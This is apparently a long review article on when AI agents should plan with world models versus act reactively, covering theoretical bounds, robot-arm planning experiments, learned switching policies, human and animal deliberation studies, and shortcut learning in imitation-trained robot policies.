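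The dynamics in this example are trivial, and giving the imitator a description of them would not help it. The planner does better because it can look up the reward for an action on a task it has never practised. Zhang and colleagues show that if the planner had to learn each task's reward by trial, it would face the same penalty as the imitator. They also state that the theorem does not prove planning better than behaviour cloning when both receive the same observations. The planner's advantage depends on success being measurable on unseen tasks. This is easy for the hospital robot, since a clock can time a trip to any destination, but it would be much harder if the new job were to comfort an anxious patient.

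Planning also needs enough tasks to win. To bring the shortfall down to ε, the planner needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, while the imitator needs about HSC/ε. The planner needs fewer when

C > H⁴SA / ε

With only a few tasks, imitation is the better method, and its error also falls faster as the amount of data K grows, in proportion to 1/K rather than 1/√K. With 10 steps, 20 states, two actions and a tolerated shortfall of one point out of ten, the theorem's threshold for planning to win is 400,000 tasks. This is a worst-case bound that omits constants, so in practice planning may start to win with far fewer tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage for planning with 1,000 episodes and 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot at a single worktable is in the range that favours planning, because the table is simple and people can ask for an open-ended list of jobs.

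### When the best action is more complicated than the world

In the second theorem, neither learner sees the rewards, so the planner no longer starts with an advantage. Each learner gets a numerical description of every task and has to generalise from it.

The proof's example can be pictured as a clock. Each task is a target position for the hour hand. The agent enters one of two rooms, then presses a button. One room has 12 buttons at the whole hours, and the other has 12 at the half hours. The agent earns more reward the closer its button is to the target. If the target is ten past three, the agent should go to the whole-hour room and press three o'clock, but if it is twenty past three, the agent should go to the other room and press half past three. As the target moves once round the dial, the best room changes 24 times.

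A planner only has to learn where the buttons are and how the reward falls with distance. It works out the best room when the task arrives, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The imitator has to represent all 24 changes in which room is best. If it compares the rooms using a polynomial of degree n in the sine and cosine of the target angle, the polynomial can change sign at most 2n times round the dial. The imitator therefore needs a degree of at least 12, however much data it has.

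This result applies only to policies of that form. Zhang and colleagues bound the degree of the polynomial, not the number of parameters. In the clock example, the single function cos 12θ changes sign in exactly the right places, so a policy that happened to contain it could have very few parameters.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a larger gap of this kind. The state in their example is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step the first digit drops off and the rest shift one place left, and the agent earns about a point if the dropped digit was a 1. The agent can only choose whether to flip one digit that is still H steps from the front. For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The best policy is to flip the digit whenever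 it is 0, but as a function of the state, that policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or more than two million when H is 20.

A network of fixed depth can come close to the best score here only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in H. Adding depth helps because each extra layer can multiply the number of pieces. A little planning has a similar effect, since looking k steps ahead and then using a learned value estimate can give a policy with 2^k times as many pieces as the estimate has.

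Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics can also be harder to learn than good actions. It is very hard to predict how a crowd will move through a hospital lobby, but easy to learn to stop when somebody comes within a metre. The argument for planning applies where the dynamics are simple and the best actions are complicated, and nobody knows how many practical tasks are like that.

### Learning more from the same data

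A fairer test of world models gives a model-based and a model-free learner the same recorded transitions. The model-free learner can replay these transitions many times, and its value estimates can also generalise to new situations, so it isn't obvious that a world model would add anything. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) examines when it does.

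The theorem covers deterministic worlds with a known reward. It starts from a set of possible worlds, each with its own value function, which gives the worth of every action in every state. A model-free learner can discard a value function that is inconsistent with a recorded transition, such as one that rates a move highly when the move led somewhere worthless. A model-based learner first discards every world that conflicts with the data, then keeps only the value functions of the remaining worlds. It never keeps more candidates than the model-free learner, and sometimes keeps fewer. The advantage disappears if the possible worlds have no structure, because a transition in one place then gives no information about any other.

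The researchers illustrated this with a nine-cell maze. The goal was the top left corner, and each step subtracted a point from the score. The training data included every move in mazes with one blocked cell. The test mazes had two blocked cells, and the researchers varied how much data from these mazes the learners got.

In one version, the learners saw only the moves along the correct path. In one new maze, the correct move from the bottom middle cell was right, but in every maze with one blocked cell, moving right from there had been worse than moving up. The model-free learner had no data on what other moves would do in the new maze, and it failed, as the researchers had predicted. The world model had learned a local rule that the agent can enter any cell that isn't blocked, and it used this rule to predict the missing moves. A policy trained on these imagined moves succeeded. When the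 data covered only the cell farthest from the goal, training on single imagined moves was not enough, but training on imagined sequences of ten moves was.

The finished agents used the world model only in training, so these results don't yet show a need to plan at decision time. The case for such planning rests on the version of the experiment with no data from the test mazes. Every agent failed there because the imagined sequences started from recorded situations and so never reached the new mazes. Young and colleagues point out that planning at decision time would help, since the agent could start its predictions from the maze in front of it. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is sound as long as the model's local rule holds in the new maze.

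In larger experiments, the benefit again depended on the task's structure. Learned models beat replay in the more complex versions of two tasks, one with randomly generated mazes and one in which the agent had to switch on every button in a grid. In an open grid with no general rule to discover, the model could only memorise transitions, and it fell further behind replay as the grid grew. A high score does not prove that the world model is accurate. In the harder versions of a task that rewarded only one exact order of actions, agents trained with some learned models did better than agents trained with a perfect model. Those models wrongly predicted some reward for near misses, which gave the agents something to improve on.

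### A robot that previews its actions

Zhang and colleagues tested their planner on robot arms, mostly in simulation. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, uses images of the scene to propose a target for the gripper, such as a point above a mug. A controller converts the target into movements. The world model, adapted from a video generator, then produces a short clip of the predicted result from several camera views.

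The vision-language model checks the clip for large errors. If the clip shows a can about to hit the rim of a basket, for example, the model raises the target. For finer positioning, the planner also considers four neighbouring points, each about half an object's width away, and produces a clip for every candidate. The model picks the best one and the robot carries it out.

The world model receives each planned movement as drawings of the robot's skeleton, one for each future frame. These already show where the arm will go, so the model mainly has to predict how objects respond. In tests on new movements, it predicted more accurately than models that received the commands as numbers.

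The researchers compared the planner with π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from demonstrations to turn images and instructions into movements. They tested four kinds of unfamiliar situation:

- Five composed tasks in simulation, each made of two tasks that the policies had practised separately, such as putting a can of soup and then a can of tomato sauce in a basket.
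- Six simulated tasks in which the researchers had moved the objects to new places.
- Two novel tasks in simulation, placing a can and stacking cubes, with no expert demonstrations.
- Two novel tasks on a real arm, placing a green or a purple can in a basket, also without demonstrations.

The comparison used 50 trials of each simulated task and 20 of each real one. It also included DreamSteer, which samples most of its candidate actions from π0.5, predicts their outcomes and picks the best. Another system in the comparison was a version of the new planner that carried out its proposals without previewing them.

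| Share of trials that succeeded | π0.5 | DreamSteer | Planner without previews | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed tasks | 9.6% | 20.0% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| New layouts | 1.7% | 10.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| Novel tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| Novel tasks on the real arm | 0.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

π0.5 was not a weak policy on familiar ground. It succeeded in 95.8 per cent of trials on the kind of single task it had trained on. On the composed tasks it often finished the first half and then stalled, even though the vision-language model had given it the instruction for the second half. None of its demonstrations started from the position in which the first task ended. The exception was putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, where it succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, perhaps because the gripper was already next to the drawer. On the new layouts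 it often reached for the place where the object had stood in training.

The novel tasks were a harder test of imitation. In simulation, the researchers trained both the world model and π0.5 on the same 50 exploratory attempts. None came from an expert, so π0.5 was learning to copy clumsy behaviour. For the real robot, they used ten failed attempts to place the green can.

This makes the comparison a poor measure of what π0.5 could do with good demonstrations, but it shows a practical advantage of world models. They can learn from failed attempts, which are bad examples to copy but still provide accurate evidence of what follows from an action. After training on the ten failures, the world model could predict successful placements, although its training data contained none. The planner then succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the green can and 60 per cent with the purple can, which had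 not appeared in the failed attempts.

### How much came from imagined outcomes

The planner without previews used the same vision-language model and controller as the full planner, and the same trained grasping policy where there was one. The researchers even added warnings about common failures to its instructions. Comparing the two planners therefore isolates the world model's contribution.

This simpler planner accounts for 32 of the 62 percentage points by which the full planner beat π0.5 on the composed tasks, 36 of 80 on the new layouts, and 30 of 68 on the simulated novel tasks. Roughly half of the gain in simulation therefore came without a world model. The vision-language model could find an object that had moved and go on to the second half of a job without a preview. It may have done some planning in its written reasoning, but these gains are not evidence that an agent needs a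 separate world model.

On the real robot, most of the gain came from the previews. The simpler planner succeeded in 4 of 40 trials and the full planner in 26. Forty trials is a small sample, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The vision-language model kept steering the can into the basket's rim, even when warned to leave enough clearance, but it could correct the movement once a clip showed the collision.

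Each stage of previewing seems to have helped. On four of the composed tasks, the simpler planner succeeded in about 41 per cent of trials on average. Previewing and correcting the proposed movement raised this to about 56 per cent, and comparing neighbouring positions raised it to 64 per cent. It reached 72 per cent when the planner also previewed the grasp that would follow from each position. This last preview can distinguish between two positions above a mug that look equally good, by showing that the gripper closes on the mug from only one of them.

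The clips also had to be accurate enough to guide the choice of action. The researchers took 50 groups of candidate actions from each simulated setting and had the vision-language model choose the best in each group twice, once from the clips and once from the simulator's true outcomes. The two choices agreed in 78 to 90 per cent of groups, depending on the setting. Agreement doesn't mean the choice was right, since the model could make the same mistake both times.

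Accurate prediction helps little if all the candidate actions are bad. DreamSteer could preview actions, but most of its candidates came from a policy that had stalled or was reaching for the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues also tested VLMPC, an earlier planner that randomly varies a proposed action. They gave it the simulator's true outcomes, in effect a perfect world model. With 16 candidates, it succeeded in 46 per cent of trials on composed tasks and 50 per cent on new layouts. The full planner did much better on both with only six candidates and imperfect clips. On the novel tasks the two were almost equal, at 76 and 78 per cent.

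### Hand-made parts and slow decisions

The designers of the full planner supplied much of its structure. They laid out the stages by hand and set the search distances from the size of the objects. They also wrote two fixed gripper routines, which they used for every novel task. To grasp, the gripper descends, closes and lifts, and to release, it opens and withdraws. These routines contain no information about where objects are. But a robot that had to unscrew a lid would probably need another routine, so the results don't show that the planner could handle every new task.

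It is also slow. Generating a 20-frame clip, which covers one second of movement, takes about 17 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Checking and correcting a proposal takes about 30 seconds in all, and comparing neighbouring positions can take two to three minutes. A complete task on the real robot, using only the correction stage, took about two minutes. Even the much simpler planner of Sobal and colleagues ran about 100 times slower than the policies they compared it with.

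Faster video models would shorten these times, but for now the method suits scenes that stay still while the robot plans. A two-minute delay is too long to save a can that is slipping out of the gripper, and slips caused 4 of the real robot's 14 failures. Zhang and colleagues kept the delay tolerable by planning only at the start of each subtask. In the composed tasks and new layouts, they also left the grasping to a small policy trained on demonstrations. For the new layouts, that policy had only five demonstrations per task and failed when it had to do the whole task alone, but it could grasp an object once the planner had moved the arm close enough.

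## The case for switching between reaction and planning

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which parts of a job their robot would plan and which a trained policy would handle, so the robot planned even when a subtask was easy. Supporters of switching want the agent to make that choice itself as it works. They think a policy may deserve trust in one situation but not in another, and that the choice should also depend on how much time or computation planning would take.

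### What experts gain from thinking longer

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. A chess program then rated the first move each player mentioned and the move the player finally chose. The final moves were better for both strong players (average rating 2194) and weaker ones (1836), especially in difficult positions. The strong players kept their first move 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent of the time in difficult ones. The weaker players kept theirs 50 and 25 per cent of the time.

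Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, point out that the first move a player mentions may not be a first impression. In similar experiments, players spent two or three minutes familiarising themselves with the position before proposing a move. If players did the same in this experiment, it compared shorter thinking with longer thinking, and may understate how much thinking adds to a first glance. Chassy and colleagues also found that players can judge a lot at a glance. They showed 63 strong players each position for five seconds and asked which side stood better. Playing strength accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the players' errors, though judging a position is a different task from choosing a move.

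Even grandmasters play worse when they have to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents, one played at about three minutes per move and the other at about 7.5 seconds. In the fast games, the share of moves for which a program found something better rose from 20 to 27 per cent, and the average error grew from about 1 pawn to 1.45. They also cast doubt on the idea that a master loses little by playing many opponents at once. When Garry Kasparov played this way, his results matched a rating of 2646 instead of 2750. Other researchers have noted that such a drop would have taken him from first in the world to about sixtieth.

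Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* covers a study of tournament games in which quicker moves were better on average. This comparison can't show what more thinking adds in a given position, because players move quickly when the right move is obvious and slow down when they are stuck.

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 12 million online games. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deep search would improve on the move that a shallow search would pick. Players took longer where the improvement was larger, and the relationship was stronger among better players. Expertise therefore seems to include a sense of when to stop and think.

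### When planning is worth its cost

Russek and colleagues trace the underlying rule to work in AI by Russell and Wefald (1991), who treated a computation as an action with its own benefits and costs. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, define the best planning strategy in the same spirit, as the one that maximises the expected value of the finished plan minus the cost of every mental step that went into it. For a single decision, the rule is to plan when

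expected value after planning − expected value of reacting > cost of planning

In the hospital robot example, the benefit of planning depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much time the change saves. Suppose the robot can work out from the laundry's timetable exactly where the trolleys are, but the calculation takes time. On an ordinary day, trolleys block the left corridor one time in ten and the reactive policy turns left. Planning changes the decision only if the corridor is blocked, and then it saves 90 − 50 = 40 seconds. The expected saving is 0.1 × 40 = 4 seconds, so planning is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4 seconds. On a busy day, when the chance of a blockage is 40 per cent, turning left is still the better reaction, but the expected saving from planning rises to 0.4 × 40 = 16 seconds. If the trolleys are certain to be there and the policy already turns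 right, planning saves no time.

The agent has to estimate the benefit of planning before it plans, and an exact estimate would often take as much work as the plan itself. It needs a signal that takes less computation, and most proposals use some measure of uncertainty.

### Habit and planning in rats

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain chooses between habit and planning by comparing how uncertain each one is. They wanted to explain experiments in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them, and test whether it still presses the lever when no pellets arrive. A moderately trained rat presses much less, as if it foresaw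 the unwanted pellet, but an extensively trained rat keeps pressing.

In the model, one controller searches through a learned world model, and the other stores a single value for each action, like the robot's estimated trip times. Both also track the uncertainty in their estimates as a variance. For each action, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

The planner's estimates are more certain at first because it learns more from limited experience. A single discovery about the pellet changes its estimate of every action that leads to the pellet, while stored values change one step at a time. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error, since no animal can follow every branch, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. With enough practice, habit therefore takes over the lever press, which is further from the food, while the planner keeps control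 of the last step, entering the tray. The planner also keeps control of the lever press when there are two actions and two kinds of food, because the rat then gets less practice at each. The rats in the experiments behaved in broadly the same way, although the evidence about the tray is weaker.

Variance in this model measures the rat's uncertainty about a lever's value and excludes randomness in the reward itself. If a lever gives a reward half the time and the rat has learned this, the lever's value isn't uncertain at all.

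The model is less useful as a guide to building an AI agent. It picks the controller that is likely to be more accurate without accounting for the time planning takes, although Daw and colleagues suggest weighing that too. A habit's certainty is also based on past experience. When the pellets lose their appeal, the lever's stored value becomes wrong but stays as certain as before, so the rule keeps choosing the habit. The hospital robot would have the same problem if the staff gave it a new destination, and it would need some other reason to start planning.

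### Learning when to switch

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an agent to make this choice from experience, with time as the only cost. They used five simulated tasks:

- Box Push, a small version of Sokoban with three boxes.
- DoorKey, in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal.
- Fetch, in which a robot arm reaches around obstacles.
- Maze, in which the agent finds its way through a grid.
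- Navigation, in which the agent moves freely around obstacles.

The reactive part of the agent is four neural networks trained by behaviour cloning on a planner's solutions. They trained on half of the layouts, normally ten out of twenty, so the other half was unfamiliar. The agent averages the four outputs to get an action and calculates an uncertainty score. In Fetch and Navigation, where an action is a list of numbers, the score is the sum of the variances in the networks' outputs for each number, so it is zero if all four propose the same movement.

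In the other three tasks, each network gives a probability for every possible move. The score is the entropy of their average, P:

u = −Σ P(a) × log P(a)

A high u can reflect either disagreement among the networks, which is the ignorance Daw and colleagues wanted to measure, or harmless indifference between actions. If two networks are sure of left and two are sure of right, the average is half and half, and u is about 0.69. But u is also about 0.69 if all four networks give left and right an equal chance, perhaps because both routes are equally short, and in that case reacting would do no harm.

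A separate switching policy decides what to do with this score. It also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, with all three values given for the current decision and the three before it. Labiosa and Hanna deliberately didn't show it the scene, because a switching policy that had to interpret unfamiliar scenes would have the same trouble as the networks it supervises.

The switching policy can take one reactive step or ask for a short, medium or long plan, which in Box Push means 5, 10 or 15 steps. The agent carries out the whole plan before it decides again. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds 0.5 units for each step of the plan, so

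time for a plan of k steps = k + 0.5k

If each reactive step takes 1 unit and each planned step takes 1.5, a 10-step plan takes 15 units. Reacting is better if the reactive policy would reach the goal in 12 steps, but planning is much better if it would wander for 40. Switching partway can beat both. If the reactive policy gets the first five steps of a 10-step route right but not the rest, the agent can react for five steps and plan the last five, for a total of 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 units.

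The switching policy never does this calculation. It learned through model-free reinforcement learning which choice tends to get the agent to the goal soonest, given its inputs. It is therefore a reactive policy too, and its decisions about when to plan also rely on learned intuition.

The table compares it with agents that always made the same choice. The return is the negative of the total time, so numbers closer to zero are better.

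| Task | Switching | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

Switching came first in all five tasks. It took less than half the time of the best fixed strategy in Fetch and a little over half in Box Push, but the gain was only about 8 per cent in DoorKey and 4 per cent in Navigation. Labiosa and Hanna did not compare it with a simple hand-written rule, such as planning whenever the score passes a threshold. The results therefore show that switching helps, but not whether an agent needs to learn when to switch.

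The agent reacted in 44 per cent of its decisions in Box Push and 51 per cent in Maze, about as expected when half the layouts are familiar. When the researchers raised the share of familiar layouts, it reacted more often, and when every layout was familiar it stopped planning. It also planned less when the penalty for planning was higher. But the mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed, so the agent had apparently learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

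A small amount of noise made agents react more often and make fewer long plans. In the noisy grid tasks, a random action replaced the chosen one about one time in ten, and in Fetch and Navigation the researchers added small random errors to each movement. Averaged over all five tasks, the share of reactive decisions rose from about 45 to 70 per cent, while long plans fell from roughly 20 to 5 per cent. At the grid tasks' level of noise, a 15-step plan has only about a one-in-five chance of running without a random action. The agent doesn't look again until the plan ends, whereas the reactive policy looks at every step.

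This advantage comes partly from the design. Sobal and colleagues' planner replanned after every move, which would take far more units here. On a ten-step route, planning the rest of the way at every step would take 37.5 units (27.5 for planning and 10 for movement), compared with 15 for planning once. With still more noise, the share of reactive decisions fell back slightly, and short and medium plans became slightly more common.

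### What the switching policy relies on

Labiosa and Hanna also retrained the switching policy with one input removed at a time. The full version had an average return of −24.1 across the five tasks. Without the history of earlier decisions, the average fell to −43.5, and without the uncertainty score it fell to −36.8.

Removing the history lowered the average return more than removing the score did, mostly because of Box Push, where mistakes can be irreversible. The return there dropped to −110.7 without the history and −73.9 without the score. Across the other four tasks, the average was about −24 with every input, −26.8 without the history and −27.6 without the score.

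Without the score, switching did no better than the best fixed strategy in four of the five tasks. The exception was Fetch, where switching had a return of −16.1 and the best fixed strategy had −30.0. An agent that can't tell when a situation is unfamiliar to its reactive policy may as well plan every time.

Removing the distance to the goal from the policy's inputs improved the result in Box Push from −24.3 to −20.9, and removing the previous choice improved the result in Navigation from −39.6 to −37.9. A policy that made the best use of its inputs would ignore an unhelpful one, so training had not found the best way to switch.

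The study made the switching problem easier than it would be in a hospital. The planner had a perfect world model, so the agent had a reliable alternative whenever reaction looked doubtful. With a learned world model, the planner might be as unreliable as the policy in an unfamiliar place, and the agent would need to judge the uncertainty of both, as in the model of Daw and colleagues. The environment also didn't change while the agent planned. The researchers chose which half of the layouts the networks trained on, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar layouts was unusually clear. It is harder to say how far an agent can rely on uncertainty scores in general.

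### Learning from planned actions

An agent that plans in unfamiliar situations also produces examples of what to do in them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built a training method on this idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In this form of amortized planning, a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides a stronger search.

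Labiosa and Hanna tried a simpler version in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze. The planner was already close to perfect, so only the reactive networks needed training. Whenever the agent followed a plan, it stored the state and the planned action, and the networks regularly trained on these records by behaviour cloning. As they improved, their uncertainty scores fell and the switching policy called the planner less often, until by the end of training the agent only reacted.

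The agent plans mostly where its networks are uncertain, so the new training examples come mostly from situations where the policy needs them, and they stop coming once the networks have learned. The rats similarly shifted from planning to habit as they practised. But the AI agents kept meeting the same set of layouts. A robot that keeps getting new jobs would still need its planner, and Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the switching policy would detect that the networks had got worse, for instance by forgetting an old task while learning a new one.

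### Language models that decide when to plan

A language-model agent that plans in writing has to decide how often to plan. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The paper counted any written plan as planning, whether or not it compared the outcomes of different actions. The agent keeps its plan in view and follows it until it writes a new one.

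The benefit of a new plan is the expected future reward with that plan minus the expected future reward with the current one. The drawbacks include the text the model has to produce, the delay, and instability, since an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish anything. The delay was zero here because the game pauses until the agent acts.

Instability affected how well the agents did. The researchers first had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 plan at fixed intervals without extra training. In Crafter, it did better when it planned every four steps than when it planned at every step or never. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most. The best interval varied with the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best on the route-finding task with no plan or a single plan at the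 start.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the large model had planned at varied intervals, and then practised in Crafter by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) produced.

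| Model and training | When it planned | Reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, practice only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Small, practice only | When it chose to | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Small, imitation and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
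| Small, imitation and practice | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The small model that had learned when to plan scored slightly higher than the large model's best score, with 85 per cent less text. The large model had no training in the game, though, so a fairer comparison is with the small model that went through the same two stages without plans, and that one scored only 0.298. A small model that practised with the freedom to plan, but had never seen good examples, did worse than one that didn't plan at all.

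The trained agent still managed its plans rather poorly. According to ratings by another language model, it completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the rest, about four in ten, nor had a good reason to drop them. All the training was in one game, with a model far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the best planning frequency for current agents could be quite different.

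In a further test, Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for every token of a plan. It wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest it had absorbed much of the planning into its policy, as the networks of Labiosa and Hanna did. Even so, they argue for keeping written plans, because people can read and replace them. With plans written by a person, the trained agent collected a diamond, the game's hardest goal, which it had never done on its own.

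## Whether training reveals the regularities that matter

A reactive policy relies on a stable relationship between what it observes and which action works, while a planner relies on one between actions and their results. An agent that switches between the two also needs its uncertainty to rise when its policy is about to fail. A network can learn these relationships only if they exist and appear in the training data. A policy that has missed the right relationship can still look skilled, because tests usually repeat the training conditions.

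### Where a policy learns and where it acts

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns something with the setting where they use it. A learning environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's main example is a manager who learns from past employees how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test to choose new employees. The hospital robot could face the same kinds of mismatch between learning and use.

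| Match between learning and use | Hiring manager | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Scores predict performance perfectly | A warning light at the junction always shows when trolleys block the corridor |
| Approximate, because of random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | The warning light occasionally fails at random |
| Learning left out some cases | The firm never hired people with low scores, so the manager never saw how they would do | The robot trained by day and now also works at night |
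| Only some of the learned cases still occur | Strong candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | The robot trained all week and now works only on Mondays |
| Something systematic altered the results during learning | People with high scores also got excellent mentors | Porters cleared the corridor whenever engineers came to train the robot |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by looks, which have no bearing on performance | The robot goes by the colour of a poster |

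The first two rows describe kind learning environments, and the rest describe wicked ones. The next three rows show forms of distribution shift: new situations, familiar situations in new proportions, and a changed link between an action and its result. The poster would be a useless cue even if nothing changed.

The Monday robot shows why more data may not help. Suppose trolleys block the left corridor on 10 per cent of trips over the week but on half of Monday's trips. A policy that can't observe the day learns the weekly average and keeps turning left. On Mondays that takes 20 + 70 × 0.5 = 55 seconds on average, against 50 for the detour. Another year of driving would only confirm the weekly average. The policy would learn the Monday pattern from the same trips if it also received the day as an input. Hogarth and colleagues similarly argue that a changing environment can still be kind if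 people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

The right remedy depends on why a policy lacks the pattern it needs. If no stable pattern exists, as with share prices, neither more training nor planning with the same information will help. If one exists but the data leave it out, engineers can collect data on the missing situations or use a world model that predicts them. The data may also contain a misleading cue that the policy can learn in place of the pattern, because the cue accompanies the right action during training. This is the hardest problem to notice, since the policy does well until the cue no longer accompanies the right action.

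### A cue that works only in the recordings

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate such a substitute with two networks that learn to drive by copying the same person. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second attends to pedestrians and drives well. The first has confused an effect of braking with its cause.

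A policy can make this mistake and still score almost perfectly on recordings. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds. A policy that brakes whenever the light is already on agrees with the driver in 598 of every 600 pictures, or 99.7 per cent. It is wrong only in the first picture of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first picture after braking ends, when the light is still on. But when this policy drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

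De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by showing the policy its previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Policies with and without this information predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the number improved the policy's predictions but worsened its play. The researchers also cite an earlier driving study in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert more accurately than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4.

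*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It blames limited data and the feedback that occurs when the policy's actions change what it sees next. The braking example partly supports this objection. The first picture of each stop shows that the pedestrian matters, and although it is only one picture in 600, a network with enough recordings could learn from it. In some of the experiments, the policies with the extra information caught up as the number of demonstrations increased.

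But more recordings help only if they show the real cause of the braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and so turns on the brake light. If a parked van hides the pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver, the brake light may remain the best recorded cue for when to brake, no matter how many recordings there are.

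De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. If the policy observes n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network that can choose actions using any of these sets while ignoring the other features. Then they either let it act using different sets and compare the scores, or ask the expert what to do in states where the sets disagree most. A set that includes the brake light but leaves out the road would soon do badly on either test.

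### What robot policies rely on

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of five of their ten policies before and after four of the changes.

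| Policy | Original | New camera view | New starting pose of the arm | New wording | New object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Some of the changes were large, though the researchers describe them as modest. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. But the tasks stayed the same, and a person would have little trouble with them.

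New wording seemed to do less damage, but further tests suggested this was because the instructions had little influence on behavior. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to go for the soup. The scene had apparently been enough to identify the task in training, so the policy had little need to learn what the words meant.

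The figures for new layouts also overstate how well the policies cope, because they combine adding objects with moving the target. Several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target moved. Zhou and colleagues moved the target by set distances and found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of trials with changed positions, and the other two in none. The arm often reached for the place where the object had stood in training, as π0.5 did in the new layouts that Zhang and colleagues used to test their planner. When the salad dressing was removed from the table, the policy closed its gripper on empty air, and it made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

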